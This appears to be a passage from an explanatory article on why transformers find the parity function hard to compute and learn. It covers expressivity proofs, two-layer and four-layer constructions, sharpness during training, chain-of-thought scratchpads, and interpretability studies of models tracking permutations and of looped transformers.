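| Parity of all bits | 3 | 101 |

Average sensitivity also equals Σ |T|·f̂(T)², the average size of the sets in the Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. These squares add up to 1, so the average is n only for the parity of all n bits and its negation.

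The parity of three chosen bits has a sensitivity of 3 however long the string is. Transformers learn such sparse functions well, as Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Learning becomes difficult when the number of relevant bits grows with the length of the string.

### What a transformer can express

An attention head scores every position it can see, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average information from the positions. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, first studied a simplified version called hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. He proved that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can compute parity for inputs of every length.

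The proof fixes a small share of the bits, say 10%, at values that attract the heads' attention. On long enough strings, the output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, no matter how long the string is. Flipping any of the other remaining bits reverses the parity but leaves the output unchanged. Furst, Saxe and Sipser had used a similar idea for AND/OR circuits. By contrast, a hard-attention transformer can check whether a string contains only 1s, because a head can attend to a 0 if there is one, and a single 0 makes the answer no.

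Ordinary soft attention gives every position some weight, so that proof doesn't cover it. Hahn showed that one bit can then change the output only by an amount proportional to 1/n, if the network's other operations are smooth enough. Such a network could still be right on every string, but its confidence would fall towards 50% as strings got longer.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity. Its input has n positions, with a marker at position 0 and bits in the other n − 1. Each position i carries the numbers i/n and (−1)^i. Let m be the number of 1s.

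1. In the first layer, a head gives every position equal weight, so its average is m/n.
2. The MLP at each position computes [ReLU(m − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(m − i) + ReLU(m − i + 1)]/n. This is 1/n at position m and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them shows whether position m is odd or even.

The string 10110 has three 1s, so the network marks position 3. That position is odd, so the parity is 1. This is the counting method from the four-neuron network for three bits, except that the numbered positions take the place of extra neurons, so the network can stay the same size as the string grows.

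The construction gave the right answer on every string Chiang and Cholak tested, with lengths from 1 to 1,000, but only by a small margin. When n is even, the value that determines the answer is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads' attention is weighted toward odd or even positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004.

Layer normalization, a common step that divides activations by their standard deviation, can amplify this small difference. Chiang and Cholak prove that it can make the network as confident as desired. But in practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the network's confidence still falls as the input gets longer.

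The construction also requires the length of the whole string to be available at every position. Most language models use causal masking, which limits each position to information from earlier tokens, so the number of tokens still to come isn't available. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) discusses two later constructions. One has three layers and doesn't depend on length, but it doesn't work with causal masking. The other has two layers and works with causal masking, but it needs hard attention and layer normalization without the added constant.

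Their own construction has four layers and avoids all these requirements. The first layer splits the input string into a fixed number M of interleaved strings, each with relatively few 1s. The next three layers count the 1s in each of these strings and concentrate attention on the position with that number, to retrieve whether the number is odd or even. The last MLP combines the M parities with a lookup table of 2^(M−1) neurons, whose size doesn't depend on the input's length because M is fixed.

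### Why one layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also settled whether a single layer could compute parity at every length. Their proof shows that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows too slowly:

1. The answer comes from the last position, so only the attention at that position matters. If the last bit is fixed, each number a head produces is a ratio of two weighted sums of the other bits, because what bit i contributes to the average depends only on bit i.
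2. The rest of the layer has a fixed size. Its answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degree doesn't grow with n.
3. Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes one of these signs. By a 2014 theorem of Daniel Kane, the average sensitivity of each sign is at most about √n, multiplied by a power of log n.
4. The average sensitivity of the whole transformer has the same kind of limit, but parity needs n. On long enough strings, the transformer must make mistakes.

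The limit is nearly exact, since one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is also about √n. The proof rules out computing parity with one layer, and Chiang and Cholak's construction does it with two, so two is the minimum.

The theorem applies to a single transformer that has to handle strings of every length. For strings of a fixed length n, one layer can average the bits and pass the result to an MLP with n + 1 neurons, which counts the 1s.

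### Why training struggles

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same position numbers and the same number of layers and heads as their construction. They tried many settings, but none of the transformers learned parity. A possible reason is that the construction needs one weight to be very precise. It uses a weight of 1 to pass m/n to the MLP. If that weight were 1.002 and the string had 500 1s, the network would mark position 501 instead of 500 and give the wrong answer. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of finding the correct value.

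Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer that computes parity on long strings has a similar weakness. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights shift by a small random amount. For outputs of ±1, the sharpness on very long strings is at least the average sensitivity divided by the string length, minus a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. For parity this ratio is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. A random shift of any size, however small, can therefore ruin the answers on long enough strings. For majority, the ratio shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, so the theorem implies no such problem.

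The weakness comes from how the network compensates for attention, which averages over the whole string and so dilutes the influence of each bit. The network needs either very large weights or strong amplification from layer normalization to restore that influence. Layer normalization amplifies by dividing by a very small number, and a slight change to the weights usually changes that number a lot.

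Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, separately for each length and with ten random starts per function. The sharpness increased steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly increased, for three other functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits). In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, the sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. Transformers can therefore learn parity at a fixed, short length, even though Chiang and Cholak's attempts failed.

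The same theory predicts that when several functions fit the training data, transformers will tend to learn a less sensitive one. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random Boolean function. The function each network learned had a lower average sensitivity than the one used to label the strings.

The theorem describes the region around a solution, not the path that training takes to reach it. It applies to transformers without causal masking, in the limit of very long strings. It helps explain why training is difficult, but it doesn't predict the string length at which training will fail.

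### Why longer strings cause failures

Sharpness also affects length generalization. If training ends near a correct solution but not exactly at it, the network may be correct at the lengths it trained on but wrong on sufficiently long strings. The recurrent network that van Rossem and Saxe trained on short strings did not have this problem.

A theorem of Pasten and colleagues (2025), used in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason why transformers fail at parity. It applies to transformers with causal masking whose position encodings stay within a bounded range, as most current ones do. If two strings have the same length and the same last token, and differ in a small enough share of their tokens, the model assigns them almost the same output probabilities. Flipping one bit before the last changes only a tiny share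 of a long string, but it reverses the parity. If the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 90% before the flip, it still assigns that answer close to 90% afterward, when it is wrong.

A model of this kind can't give the correct parity with confidence for strings of every length. The constructions don't contradict this, because they either lose confidence on long strings or break one of the theorem's assumptions. In the four-layer construction, for instance, the position encodings grow without limit.

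Veličković and colleagues also trained a small transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and tested it on 128. They saved the network every 100 steps and compared each version's accuracy with its perplexity, which is lower when the model gives correct answers a higher probability. On strings of the training lengths, lower perplexity almost always went with higher accuracy (the correlation between log-perplexity and the accuracy score was −0.94). On 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Choosing a version by its perplexity on long strings could therefore lead a researcher to pick a bad one.

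### Writing out the running parity

A transformer can compute parity in steps instead of in one pass. It writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, reading its own output as it goes. Researchers call this a scratchpad or chain of thought. For the string 10110101, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last digit is the parity of the whole string.

| Step | Parity so far | Next bit | New parity |
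|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each new parity is the XOR of two bits, so each step has a sensitivity of 2, compared with 8 for computing the answer at once. The sensitivity per step stays at 2 for strings of any length. Hahn and Rofin prove that it also stays bounded when a transformer simulates any finite automaton in this way. They trained a transformer to write running parities and found that the sharpness stayed low and increased little, even on strings of about 300 bits. When transformers had to answer at once, the sharpness was already rising between 4 and 30 bits.

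*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyzes training in a simpler case, a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. To compute the parity of k bits among d, the network generates k − 1 extra tokens, one for each two-bit XOR needed to combine the k bits. Its attention depends only on position, so it has to learn which earlier tokens to combine at each step. One layer can therefore be enough if the network runs it repeatedly, even though one pass through one layer can't compute the parity of strings of every length.

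Each step must still be very reliable, because a mistake reverses every later parity until another mistake cancels it. If each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the answer after n steps is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the answer for 300 bits is right only 77% of the time.

The model also has to attend to the right bit at each step, and this can fail on long strings too. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of a string. Those trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on 1,000-bit strings, because the many other positions diluted the attention on the first one. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string, fixed this at every training length they tried.

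### Parity inside models that track permutations

Parity can also appear inside a model that is learning something else. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trained language models to follow the order of three or five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. Every rearrangement is a series of swaps, and is odd or even depending on how many swaps it takes. Changing ABC to BAC takes one swap, so it is odd, and changing ABC to BCA takes two, so it is even. Knowing whether the total number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

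Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for each number of objects and used 90% of them for training. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it to predict the order after every step. The models learned one of two mechanisms:

- **Associative.** Each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so the length it covers can double from layer to layer. Seven doublings are enough for 100 rearrangements.
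- **Parity-associative.** Early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Later layers work out the rest of the order by combining groups.

Linear probes helped distinguish parity-associative models from associative ones. In parity-associative models, a probe could decode the parity from early layers. In associative models, it could do so only at the last layer or not at all, although the final order determines the parity. A linear probe may identify each order and still fail on parity if, for example, the activations for odd and even orders alternate around a circle.

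Activation patching supported the distinction. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. In parity-associative models, restoring them at a middle layer could recover the rest of the order but leave the parity wrong, as expected if the parity had already reached the last position by that layer. These models also had attention heads that focused on odd rearrangements, which associative models lacked.

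Models that used the parity shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. They learned the parity for the whole training length before they learned the exact order. The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. Li and colleagues could also get a model to use the shortcut by training it on parity first.

In these models, parity was easier to learn than the rest of the task, even though it depended on up to 100 rearrangements. One likely reason is that training rewarded a correct prediction after every step, so the models also practised on very short sequences. Li and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could produce the same probe and patching results. They also say they don't know whether language models use either mechanism on ordinary text.

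### A state machine in a looped transformer

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer strings without more weights. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) trained one on parity in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, using one loop per bit. They gradually raised the maximum training length from 2 bits to 21, and the network then reached 100% accuracy on 40-bit strings.

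To study how the network worked, Kaissis and colleagues gave it the alternating string 0101… and measured how much the training examples influenced each loop. The influence rose and fell every four loops. Activations at the answer position were also nearly the same four loops apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When the researchers grouped the activations into four clusters, the network moved through them in an almost perfectly regular cycle.

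A two-state parity machine would also produce a cycle of four on this input. The running parities of 0101… repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, and each of these four steps has a different combination of current bit and running parity. The four clusters could therefore be the two parity states, each combined with the two possible values of the current bit, rather than four states that the algorithm needs.

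Kaissis and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the network's final readout. They assigned the last activation to the nearest cluster and looked up that cluster's parity in a table built from a few alternating strings. This gave the right answer on all the other alternating strings they tried, including ones longer than any in training. With the same clusters, it was right about 93% of the time on the 40-bit test set.

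That is good evidence that the clusters carry parity information on other strings, but 7% of the answers were wrong, while the full network made no mistakes. The test replaced only the last step and left all the loops in place, so it didn't check whether the network moves between clusters as a state machine would on an arbitrary string. A researcher could check this by swapping activations between two strings partway through and predicting the final parity.

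### What this means for current language models

These results don't measure how accurately the leading language models of 2025 and 2026 answer parity questions at each length. Veličković and colleagues say parity is hard in practice for current AI systems, but their parity experiment used a small transformer trained only on that task. The earlier failures also involved small networks that had to answer in one pass, so they are poor evidence about a model that can write out its reasoning or run a program to count the 1s.

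Both approaches still require the model to reproduce the string correctly. Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to copy two strings, one all 0s and the other all 0s except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the model's output probabilities for the two became more alike, and its chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop too early. If a model makes this mistake when it passes a string to a program, the program will compute the parity of the wrong string.
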